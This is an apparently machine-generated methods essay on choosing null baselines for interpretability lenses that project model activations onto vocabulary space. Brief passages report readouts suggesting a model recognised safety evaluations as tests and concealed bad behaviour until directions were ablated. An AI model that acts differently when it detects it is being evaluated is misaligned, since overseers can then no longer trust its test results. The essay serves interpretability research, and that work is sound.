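# Choosing null baselines for interpretability readouts that project onto vocabulary space

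## What a vocabulary readout is and what chance means for it

Between its input and output, a language model computes long vectors of numbers that people can't understand by looking at them, so interpretability researchers often translate a vector into words. The result is a vocabulary readout, which gives one score for every entry in the model's vocabulary. People usually read it as a ranked list of the top ten or so entries. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out an unrelated sentence about a painting. They took a readout partway through the word "crookedly". Across a range of layers, "orange" ranked first, sometimes with "lemon" close behind.

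Any vector produces such a list, even one made of random numbers, and some of the random lists look meaningful too. To use a readout as evidence of what the model represents, researchers have to know what the same procedure returns when the claimed content is absent. Some claims based on readouts are important. Gurnee and colleagues also found "fake" and "fictional" in readouts from safety evaluations, and took the words as a sign that the model had recognised a test. They had further evidence, since removing the corresponding directions could bring out hidden bad behaviour, but many published readouts come with only the list.

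### From text to scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one is split into several. For Claude, "crookedly" ends in the two tokens "ook" and "edly". GPT-2, an older OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Google's Gemma-2 has 256,000.

The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a residual stream with 1,600 coordinates.

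Two operations then turn the last vector into a prediction of the next token. The final normalisation divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a weight that training has fixed (in some models it also subtracts the mean and adds a constant vector). The unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token, does the rest:

logit(t) = uₜ · norm(h)

Here h is the residual-stream vector, uₜ is the row of W for token t, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The scores are called logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities without changing their order.

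The normalisation changes the ranking through its learned weights, though not through its division by a common factor. In Gemma-2 the learned values run from about −1.10 to 81.50, and the model multiplies each coordinate by one plus that value, so a few coordinates can count for far more than the others. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) therefore calls the bare matrix product, which omits these weights, the incorrect lens for this model. Where a model also has a constant vector, part of the ranking is set before the model processes any text, because the vector's dot product with uₜ raises or lowers token t's score by the same amount for every input. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) explains this effect.

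### Three lenses

A lens applies this last step to a vector from the middle of the network. The oldest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. It takes h from an intermediate layer and changes nothing else:

logit lens: W norm(h)

Given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", GPT-2's intermediate layers ranked "oreceptor" as the top continuation, and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". Very early layers often gave nonsense such as "Garland". The lens is not guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and still yield gibberish. According to Nostalgebraist, this does not happen in GPT-2 because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, which tends to keep the coordinates the same, and because training penalises large weights, which spreads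 the computation over many small changes.

In other models the coordinates drift more. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token again in more than half the layers. Their remedy was to fit a correction for each layer, a matrix A and an offset b:

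tuned lens: W norm(Ah + b)

They chose A and b so that the resulting probabilities came as close as possible to the model's final probabilities on ordinary text. The readouts therefore predict the output much better, but this criterion also favors corrections that anticipate the answer. Gurnee and colleagues report that on problems with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip those steps and show the result.

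The lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 replaces the fitted correction with a measured one. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities: it records how far each coordinate of the final vector moves when someone nudges each coordinate of the intermediate vector by a tiny amount. They computed Jacobians from a given layer to the final one, at the same position and at all later positions, and averaged them over a thousand prompts. The average, J, goes where A stood:

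Jacobian lens: W norm(Jh)

If J is the identity matrix I, the formula reduces to the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic invited, gives an example that shows why the Jacobian's sensitivities are preferable to a regression fit. When the model represents basketball, a regression predicts what the final layer will contain, including everything that later layers usually derive from basketball. The Jacobian isolates what the model would become more likely to output if the basketball component grew very slightly, with no time for further processing.

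Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens relies on an average of many Jacobians, which need not behave like any one of them. They show that the mean lies apart from the individual matrices in four open models. According to the invited review, which is otherwise enthusiastic, we should expect noise and many false positives in practice. Gurnee and colleagues themselves describe the readouts in roughly the first third of the layers as noisy and largely uninterpretable.

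The structure the lenses share matters more for the question of chance than their differences. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes the Jacobian lens with J on the other side of the dot product, so that each token has its own lens vector, vₜ = Jᵀuₜ, where uₜ includes the weights of the final normalisation. The readout then ranks tokens by vₜ · h, up to a common scale factor and any per-token constant. The other two lenses can be rearranged in the same way, so every readout compares one vector with a set of token vectors that does not depend on h.

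The vector h does not have to come from the residual stream. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists attention heads, single neurons and sparse autoencoder features as other things researchers project onto the vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's vectors down into many directions, few of them active at once. A feature whose top tokens include "Food" and "food" gets the label "food". Researchers make the same kind of inference, with the same risk, whichever component h comes from.

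### How a probe differs from a lens

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on a model's internal vectors to predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe computes g(Ph + c) from a vector h, where researchers fit P and c to labelled examples and g turns the result into a prediction. They score the probe with a single number, its accuracy on examples it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the vector, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress this limitation and say it also applies to the logit and tuned lenses.

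With a probe, the researcher has to name the property beforehand. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists this as a limitation of the method, but it makes statistical testing easier. A lens returns words without anyone specifying a property, and the reader then picks a theme from unlimited possibilities. A theme picked this way, such as "these words have something to do with plumbing", is much harder to get wrong for a given vector than a property named beforehand, such as "noun".

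The boundary between probes and vocabulary readouts is not perfectly sharp. Belrose and colleagues call the tuned lens a probe because they train it, although its training target is the model's own output, not a human label. A researcher who decides before seeing the data to look only at the score for "fake" is using one lens vector as a detector. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes work this way.

### Chance, with ten cards

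Suppose someone claims to sense the colour of cards lying face down. A dealer shuffles five red and five black cards, and the claimant sorts them into a red pile and a black pile of five each. The score is the number of red cards in the red pile. The null hypothesis is that the claimant has no such sense, in which case the red pile is a random choice of five cards out of ten. Of the 252 possible choices, one contains all five reds, 25 contain four, 100 contain three, and so on. These counts give the null distribution, which is how often each score would occur if the claimed effect were absent and everything else stayed the same.

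The p-value is the share of the null distribution that is at least as extreme as the observed score. Five reds give 1/252, or about 0.004. Four reds give 26/252, or about 0.10, which is weak evidence against chance. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so 0.004 is not the probability that the claimant was merely lucky. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, rejects that interpretation for the same reason.

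With more data, there are too many arrangements to list, so a computer shuffles the data instead. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard method. The computer shuffles the data many times in a way that fits the null hypothesis and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of results that equal or exceed the statistic from the real data. The real arrangement counts as one of the shuffles, so the p-value is never zero.

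The recipe depends on exchangeability, which means that rearranging the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged if the null hypothesis is true. This fails if, for example, the dealer hardly shuffles and all five cards of one colour come out before the other five, with a coin toss deciding which colour leads. A claimant with no gift who puts the first five cards on the red pile then gets a perfect score half the time. The correct p-value for a perfect score is therefore 0.5, but an analyst who shuffles the ten cards freely on a computer still reports 0.004.

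Real data often come in blocks of this kind. Winkler and colleagues mention successive brain scanner measurements, which are not exchangeable because they resemble their neighbours in time; neighbouring points on a brain map pose the same problem in space. A vocabulary has blocks too. If "operate" and "operates" have similar token vectors, a vector that happens to score well with one will tend to score well with the other, and the two will appear together in the list.

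### Meaningful lists from random vectors

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks posted a small demonstration of what this does to a readout. Marks drew random vectors in the 1,280-dimensional embedding space of GPT-2-large, with each coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution, and listed the ten tokens whose embeddings were closest in direction to each one. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so these lists are close to logit-lens readouts of noise, except that Marks left out the final normalisation and ignored the lengths of the token vectors.

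One list contained "Shelter", "wired", "Kor" and "Maul", and another contained "1900", "female", "alt" and "lvl". Neither has a theme. The third contained "determines", "distinguishes", "emphasizes", "consists", "operates" and "encompasses", as well as "operate" and "consisted". Six of its ten entries are third-person singular verbs, most of which would suit a definition. If this list had come from a layer of a model reading an encyclopedia, it would have looked like persuasive evidence that the layer was processing definitions.

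Marks estimates that "perhaps 20%" of random vectors give a list with a visible theme. This is an impression of one model, with no stated count behind it. Marks's own point was that most random vectors give a hodgepodge, and Marks offers a tentative geometric argument for why they should. Even so, 20% is a high false-alarm rate. Against this null, a list with a visible theme has a p-value of about 0.2. Someone who inspects ten unrelated random vectors should expect about two thematic lists and has a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one.

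Most people picture a meaningless readout as ten tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. If one GPT-2 token in fifty, about a thousand in all, were a third-person verb, the probability of drawing six or more of them would be about one in 80 million. Readers choose their theme after seeing the list, but even allowing for a thousand other themes of the same size, the probability of hitting any of them is at most about one in 80,000. A researcher who assumes uniform draws will therefore regard the verb list as overwhelming evidence, even though noise produces a similar list every few tries.

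Individual tokens also depart from uniform chance. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* describes an experiment that ranked the token vectors of GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens in use, against three million random directions and recorded which token came first for each. If all tokens were equally likely to come first, each would do so about 60 times. Instead, 510 tokens never came first, while the most frequent one did so 1,760 times. With random token vectors as a control, the counts ranged only from 16 to 146. Training therefore arranges the token vectors in a way that heavily favours some tokens, and the more a token is favoured, the less its place at the top of a list reveals about the vector being read.

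A lens ranks the whole vocabulary every time, so even a vector that carries no useful information can return recognisable tokens. Early layers, which have taken in little context, do not give evenly spread readouts either. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted top-ranked tokens by how common they are in text and found that the ten most frequent tokens dominate the early layers, even under the tuned lens. This is expected of a correction fitted to the model's output, since common words are the best guess when there is no other information. The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues compared its average probabilities with those of the final layer and measured a discrepancy of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure was 0.0068 bits between the final layers of a small and a large model from another family.

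So the chance list for a readout has to come from the lens itself. To build it, we run the lens on vectors that lack the claimed content and record the tokens we get by projecting onto the model's own token vectors. Marks's random vectors are the simplest such input but, unlike residual stream vectors, they are spread evenly in all directions. Belrose and colleagues note that a handful of residual stream coordinates often have far more variance than the rest, so even the one-in-five figure may be the wrong rate for noise that resembles a model's real activations.

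## Measuring what the geometry returns on its own

A lens scores each token by the dot product of that token's vector with h. If we know the average of h over many inputs and how h varies around it, we can work out which tokens tend to score highest before looking at any particular input.

### Scores without content

Let U be the matrix with one row uₜ for each token, where uₜ already includes the lens's own correction (such as the Jacobian J) and the weights of the final normalisation. Treat h as random, with mean m and covariance matrix S, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The scores Uh then have

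mean: U m

covariance: U S Uᵀ

The score of token t has mean uₜ · m and variance uₜᵀ S uₜ, and its covariance with the score of token s is uₜᵀ S uₛ. None of these quantities depends on what any one h represents.

Tokens whose vectors are aligned with m score high for every input. Tokens whose scores have a large variance reach the top more often than others, even if their average score is no higher, because a top-ten list shows only the highest scores. They also reach the bottom more often, but people rarely look there. Tokens with similar vectors have scores that rise and fall together, so when one reaches the top, its neighbours tend to as well.

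Small differences in the variance of token scores can strongly affect which tokens rank highest. Suppose the coordinates of h are independent standard normal variables. A token's score then has mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the norm, or length, of its vector. For a token of norm 1.0, a score above 4 is more than four standard deviations above the mean and has probability about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. For a token of norm 1.2, the same score is only 3.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 14 times as high. If all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens had norm 1.0, an average of 1.6 would score above 4 for each random h, so a score of 4 is roughly enough to rank first or second. If one token in ten had norm 1.2 instead, that tenth would supply about 60% of the tokens scoring above 4.

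A modest increase in a token's average score also makes it pass more often. A token of norm 1.0 whose average score is 0.67 instead of 0 passes as often as the token of norm 1.2. Similarity between tokens has an even larger effect. If two tokens of norm 1.0 have vectors with a cosine of 0.9 (a measure of how closely their directions agree, from −1 to 1), then when one passes, the other passes about a third of the time, compared with about one time in 32,000 if their vectors are perpendicular.

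We first need to subtract the average row of U from each real token vector uₜ, because adding the same vector to every row changes every score for a given h by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. In GPT-2 small, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, token vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean, so they share a large component that cannot affect the order of a logit-lens list. This component can affect a list ranked by cosine, like the ones Marks made from random vectors, because a cosine divides each token's score by the full length of its vector.

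### What the final normalisation changes

Dividing by size doesn't change the ranking for a single h, but when we estimate m and S from many inputs, we have to apply the normalisation to each vector before averaging. Otherwise a few very long vectors would dominate both estimates.

The learned weights matter more because the variance depends on their squares. In Gemma-2-27B, the largest multiplier is about 82.5, which gives that coordinate roughly 6,800 times the variance it would have with a multiplier of 1. A null computed without the weights can therefore produce quite different top tokens from the lens it is supposed to check.

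Including the weights can also cause problems, as *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* found. Each of its emotion vectors is the average activation on stories about one emotion minus the average over all 171 emotions. Projecting the "guilty" vector directly put "guilt" among the top five tokens. With the final normalisation applied, "guilt" dropped out, the list for "sad" filled with fragments, and the lists for "afraid" and "surprised" opened with fragments with no evident connection to either emotion. The list for "angry" stayed clean, and the one for "calm" arguably improved. According to the paper, an ordinary residual-stream vector has enough baseline variance to limit the effect of the large multipliers, but subtraction removes that baseline. The paper recommends the normalised lens for real activations and direct projection for difference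 vectors. This is plausible, but it is based on which lists look better, and a more legible list isn't necessarily more accurate.

By default, the TransformerLens library multiplies the normalisation weights into the unembedding matrix when it loads a model, so a projection that looks direct already includes them. Null readouts have to use the same version of the matrix as the real ones.

The constant vector that some models add at this step, β, favours common words. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) showed that in GPT-2 small, β's contribution to a token's score, uₜ · β, correlates well with how common the word is. In BERT-base, the vectors entering the output step were nearly perpendicular to β (average absolute cosine 0.08). The output step, rather than those vectors, raised the scores of common words, so a lens that copies this step also raises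 them.

### Common words, long vectors and hub tokens

Frequency also shapes the token vectors. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) derived that, in models with large vocabularies and small, concentrated logits, the logarithm of a token's average probability is approximately a linear function of its vector. One common direction therefore encodes how likely a token is overall, and experiments confirmed this. If m has a component along this direction, likely tokens score higher in every readout.

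Activations often have a component that favors frequent tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied outlier dimensions, which are last-layer coordinates with extreme values, and found that they raise the scores of frequent tokens. When the context calls for a rarer word, the other coordinates together outweigh them. A lens on a middle layer uses the same output weights, but the other coordinates may not yet offset the preference for frequent tokens at that layer.

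Frequent tokens can become hub tokens, which appear near the top for many unrelated vectors. Hubs are a known nuisance in high-dimensional data, where distances between points tend to become nearly equal and a few points end up as near neighbours of a great many others. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) proved in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that the comparison a model uses to predict the next token does not have this problem with distances. They still found strong hubs, but these were frequent tokens that are often plausible continuations, and the context influenced which of them appeared. Nuisance hubs appeared when they compared the model's vectors in other ways. The prediction hubs are harmless for prediction but a problem for someone who wants to know what is distinctive about h. Because the kind of hub depends on the comparison, a list ranked by distance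 needs a different null from a list ranked by logits.

Whether common tokens have longer vectors depends on the model. In machine translation, *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) split each logit into the norm of the word's vector, the norm of the hidden state, the cosine between them, and a constant for the word. Word-vector norms generally rose with frequency, except among the most frequent words. In one example, the cosine and the constant were higher for the correct name, "Fauci", but the norm was higher for "Chan", a more common but incorrect name. The proposed remedy was to give all word vectors the same length. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found a similar curve in the language model OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training. Output norms increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined.

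GPT-2 small shows the opposite. Many of its longest vectors belong to very rare tokens, including "glitch tokens" such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", whose vectors were barely shaped by training. These tokens also tend to have strongly negative values of uₜ · β, so the constant pushes them down while their variance brings them up. A readout without the constant loses this downward push. *Measuring Affinity* ranked tokens by the length of their projection onto the subspaces that GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads use. The projected length had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the plain norm, so much of each ranking reflected vector length. After centring the vectors and scaling them to equal length, the average correlation with the original centred norm was −0.15.

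Norms might account for part of a published result. On a multilingual prompt, Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens returned "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the answer, and such readouts suggest the model works in English internally. But the reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment suggested that English tokens may have slightly longer vectors because they are more common, which would make their logits more variable and bring them into the top ten more often. The reviewer still thought the paper's evidence as a whole pointed to English as the default.

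A difference in norm could explain why the lens ranked "big" above its translations, but not why it returned "big" rather than some other English word. If the vectors for a word and its translation point in nearly the same direction, and h contains the shared concept, both tokens score high and the one with the longer vector scores higher. It's uncertain whether English tokens have longer vectors, since there is some evidence for it in OLMo-1B and evidence against it in GPT-2 small. Outsiders can't check this in Claude because its weights are not public.

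### Words that arrive together

The covariance term produces themes. When h is noise with equal variance in every direction, the scores have covariance U Uᵀ, and singular value decomposition finds the patterns along which they vary most. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied it to the unembedding matrices of three models, without running any text through them, and listed the twenty highest-scoring tokens for each of the top thirty patterns.

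Many of the lists have obvious themes. One from Gemma-2-2B includes "Ironically", "obviously", "needlessly", "conceivably" and "inevitably", and another consists of French plural adjectives. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B yields "Instances", "Arguments", "Dependencies", "Errors" and "Constraints". Noise with a large component along one of these directions tends to return the same words.

The leading pattern's variance is 3.6 times that of the next pattern in GPT-OSS-120B, about 15 times in Gemma-2-2B and 35 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Miyashita did not subtract the average row first, so part of the gap probably comes from the component that all tokens share, which doesn't affect how tokens are ranked. Many patterns also lack a theme. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, most of the token lists mix unrelated languages and topics, which fits Marks's impression that random vectors usually produce an unrelated mix of tokens.

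Words that appear together in a readout are often variants of the same word. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, looked up the nearest neighbours of words in the input embeddings of six recent models. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the top five neighbours of "run" were all spellings of "run" with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. Across the two word families that gave the cleanest measurements, about two thirds of the top five neighbours were such variants. "Running" and "runner" were not among the nearest neighbours of "run". These are input embeddings, but Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 use the same matrix to compute output scores. If "run", "Run" and ".run" all appear in a readout, they should therefore count as one observation.

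Gurnee and colleagues sometimes reduce this redundancy by looking for a small set of token vectors whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, is closest to h, instead of taking the top tokens by score. Once "run" is in the set, adding "Run" barely improves the fit, so the set typically has fewer near-duplicates. The method doesn't help when the token vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace, as the Jacobian lens vectors do in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. In those layers, the rankings can vary in only a limited number of ways, even across unrelated inputs.

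### Offsets that come from the lens

A lens can also favor some tokens regardless of the input. The tuned lens, for example, adds the same offset b for every input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured how much of the tuned lens's performance comes from this offset. In the first third of the layers, the linear parts of the tuned lens and the logit lens were almost aligned, with a cosine of about 0.9 between their vectors for the same token, but the two lenses' readouts differed sharply. Removing b reduced the difference to nearly zero.

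The matrix A therefore had almost no effect in those layers, and the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of the bias b. Since b is the same for every input, this improvement contains no information about any particular one. The bias also helps explain why common words dominate early tuned-lens readouts.

The same paper ran into hub tokens with another method, the template lens, which gives whole words a vector even when they span several tokens. Claude wrote short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at the end of the passages for word w to get μ_w, and then computed

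t_w = (S + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and S are the mean and covariance over all the passages and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The readout ranks words by t_w · h. A small set of words appeared near the top on a high fraction of transcripts where they did not seem relevant. Gurnee and colleagues dropped these words from the vocabulary, which worked, though they say it "is not a principled approach."

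The formula suggests two possible sources of these recurring words. Multiplying by the inverse of S corrects for activations that vary more in some directions than in others, but it does not make all words' scores equally variable. If h has covariance S and we ignore λ, the variance of word w's score is (μ_w − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ_w − μ). This is the squared distance between the word's average activation and the overall average, measured relative to the usual variation. Words that occur in unusual contexts will therefore reach both extremes more often. If the transcripts also have a different average activation from the passages, each word's score shifts by a constant amount specific to that word. Comparing the mean and variance of each recurring word's score on ordinary transcripts could distinguish the two causes. Deleting the recurring words also discards the cases in which they are relevant, whereas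 comparing each score with that word's usual range would keep those cases.

### Checking a lens on unrelated inputs

These biases differ between models, layers and lenses, so measuring them is safer than predicting them. Researchers can measure them by running the lens on, say, 10,000 activations from the layer in question, each from a different document unrelated to the claim.

1. Count how often each token makes the top ten. With GPT-2's vocabulary, uniform chance would give each token about two appearances. A token that appears 500 times has a rate of 5%, so finding it in one more list is weak evidence, especially if nobody named it beforehand.

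2. Plot the norm of each token's centred vector against the rank that the token reaches in its best 1% of inputs. The average rank would hide the effect, because tokens with variable scores also sink to the bottom more often. If longer vectors reach better ranks, check which tokens they belong to, since they could be common English words in one model and glitch tokens in another. The predicted standard deviation, √(uₜᵀ S uₜ) with the centred vector in place of uₜ, takes the real spread of the activations into account and should track the ranks more closely than the norm does.

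3. Read out the mean. Average the vectors after the final normalisation and multiply by W, which gives each token's average score exactly, including any contribution from b or β. Tokens that lead both this list and a readout of interest may owe their place to the layer and the lens.

Real text is not free of content, so the counts also pick up whatever the documents have in common.

The emotion vectors from Gemma-2-27B show how much the baseline can matter. At layer 21, the median rank of each emotion's own word in its vector's readout was about 20,200 out of 256,000 tokens, and the paper calls the readout unreadable there. At layer 23 the median was about 5,400. Uniform chance would give a median of about 128,000, so even the layer 21 readout looks far better than chance. But emotion words are ordinary English words in a vocabulary full of fragments and foreign scripts, and they may rank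 around 20,000th for almost any vector. One could test this by checking where "guilty", for example, ranks in the readouts for the other 170 emotions.

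## Stating the claim and deciding what the null must keep fixed

That check would show whether the "guilty" vector promotes its own word more than the other emotion vectors do. It wouldn't show whether the whole list has a theme, or whether a model with untrained weights would produce a similar list. Each of these three claims needs its own null.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives a good example of a readout that supports several claims. Tuomi ran Phi-2, an open 2.7-billion-parameter model, on "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". In the middle layers, the logit lens returned the same common words for both prompts, such as "not", "more" and "made". Tuomi then subtracted one residual-stream vector from the other and projected the difference, which gave "fried", "crispy", "delicious" and "flavor".

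A reader might conclude that "delicious" is raised for this input, that the list is about food, that the difference vector is an unusual direction, or that training put information about food at this layer. Any of these could be true without the others.

It helps to write the null hypothesis with a "given" clause. Whatever follows "given" stays fixed in the null data, and the rest varies at random. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* uses this form for the hypothesis that animals have no preferred companions, given where and when they use the study area. For the hot dog prompt, one null hypothesis would be that "delicious" scores no higher than it does on other prompts, given the model, the lens and the position in the sentence.

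| Claim | Suitable statistic | Keep fixed | Randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| This token is raised for this input | The token's score minus its average score on comparison inputs | Model, lens, layer, token position, style of text | The input |
| This list is about one topic | Number of top-ten tokens on a topic named beforehand, counting variants of a word once | Lens and all token vectors, including their clusters | The vector being read |
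| This direction is special among directions | Change in the output when h moves a set distance along the direction | Model, distance moved, mean and covariance of the activations | The direction |
| Training put this information here | Accuracy of a probe, or a readout score | Architecture, inputs, labels, method of fitting the probe or lens | The trained weights, either all of them or those of the layers in question |

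### What each claim compares

"Raised" can mean scored higher than on other inputs, scored higher than a competing token, or ranked near the top of the vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a large gap between the last two. In a test of verb agreement, the model Pythia-6.9B scored the correct verb above the incorrect one 75% of the time, but the correct verb never ranked first in the whole vocabulary.

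A topic claim requires someone to decide which words belong to the topic. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) did this by hand. It read out steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations) from models fine-tuned to behave riskily or safely, and judged whether each of the top ten tokens related to risk or safety. At many layers, a good share did. Vectors for other tasks did not look interpretable, but this comparison was informal. A stronger comparison would mix in token lists from null vectors without telling the judge which lists those were. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a statistic that needs no judge, the total probability that the Jacobian lens gives to a set of evaluation-related tokens, with and without subtracting the total for a control set.

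Topic claims have a close parallel in brain research. *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment* (Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito, 2021) examines a common analysis that starts from a brain map, such as one of grey matter volume. Researchers score each gene by how closely its activity across the brain matches the map, then test whether the high-scoring genes concentrate in one category, such as learning. The usual null assigns genes to categories at random, much like drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary. This does not preserve the similarity between genes in the same category, which are often active in the same places, so if one matches a map by chance, others tend to match it too.

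Fulcher and colleagues ran this analysis on 10,000 brain maps made of random numbers. When they also scrambled each gene's data separately, which removed the similarities between genes, the average category was significant for only 0.002% of the maps. With the real gene data, the average was 1.5% in mice and 1.0% in humans, and the worst categories reached 23% and 25%. Published studies had also reported categories with high false-positive rates more often. The remedy was to keep the gene data fixed and randomise the brain map. For a readout, this means keeping the vocabulary fixed and randomising h.

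That null can also be misleading. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* (Cao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,000 simulated brain maps against 500 random sets of genes, randomising the maps to build the null. With the average absolute correlation as the statistic, 13 maps had a significant relationship with every set. Many of these maps correlated clearly, positively or negatively, with most genes, so any set of genes would pass the test.

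A residual-stream vector that pushes many token scores strongly up or down could do the same. Food words would beat the null, but so might words about law or weather. A claim that the list is about food in particular therefore needs a second comparison, against other topics that have about as many words, and whose words are about as similar to one another. *Coordinated cortical thickness alterations across six neurodevelopmental and psychiatric disorders* made both kinds of comparison. It tested its brain maps against random maps, then tested the genes it found against other genes with similar activity.

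When a claim is about training, the choice of which weights to randomise determines what the null tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Their null models kept the trained embeddings but randomised the weights in the layers above. Since the embeddings already carry some geographical information, this null tests whether training those layers added more, which it did in the final layers. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training contributed anything.

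A claim about training should also concern the information a network encodes, not the particular words in its readout. Tuomi read out the same contrast in five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All five distinguished the two sides of the contrast, but the average overlap between their top-ten lists was only 0.08.

### When the null is too loose

A null is too loose if it destroys structure that would be there without the claimed effect, because ordinary geometry then looks like evidence for the effect. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this criticism of two papers on how concepts are arranged in the unembedding space of Gemma-2B. Those papers found that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and that the members of a category form the corners of a regular-looking shape. The critique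 found the same patterns for categories of unrelated objects, and even with an untrained unembedding matrix.

In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. Such pairs would be rare in three dimensions, so a reader who relies on three-dimensional intuition is using a null with far too wide a spread of cosines.

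Researchers can make the same mistake with an explicit null. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, which seemed to show a serious defect in the autoencoders. But the random directions were spread evenly, unlike real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving along these directions changed the predictions more than moving along the evenly spread ones, and the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful, though the results varied considerably between layers.

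Random guessing is often too weak a null for a probe. Méloux and colleagues found that sentiment probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. With only 20 copies, though, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a single copy does at least as well as the trained model, the result is not significant at the 5% level, so this experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

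### When the null is too strict

A null is too strict if it keeps the effect under test. Suppose a researcher tries to randomise a readout by applying the same random rotation to h and to every token vector. All the dot products stay the same, so every null list is identical to the real one and the p-value is always 1.

Less obvious cases arise when the comparison inputs share the content. Tuomi compared "The capital of Japan" with "The currency of Japan" at the word "Japan". The difference gave words about places in one direction and about money in the other. Most of what the model represents about Japan cancels because both prompts mention it. The comparison works for a claim about capitals and currencies, but it can't show whether the model represents Japan.

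A few such inputs also affect the p-value, even in a large comparison set. If one comparison prompt in ten is about food and the hot dog prompt is a typical food prompt, about half of the food prompts will score at least as high as it does. The p-value will then be about 0.05, even if all the other prompts score much lower.

Lee and Heimersheim found a different problem in an earlier baseline, which moved each activation towards a random one. That direction is the random activation minus the original, so moving along it partly erases the original, and this alone has a large effect. The baseline therefore makes other directions seem less special than they are.

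### A permutation test for clouds of word vectors

Shuffling can also go wrong when it disturbs a difference that the null hypothesis allows. Ehara (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, dealt with this problem in a test of whether one word has a broader meaning than another. A language model gives a word a different vector in each context, and a broad word such as "mark" tends to have more widely spread vectors than a narrow one such as "colitis". Ehara scales every vector to length 1 and takes the length of their average:

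r = ‖(x₁ + … + xₙ) / n‖

If all the vectors point the same way, r is 1, and it falls as they spread out. Ehara computes breadth from r, and the test statistic T is the difference in log breadth between the two words.

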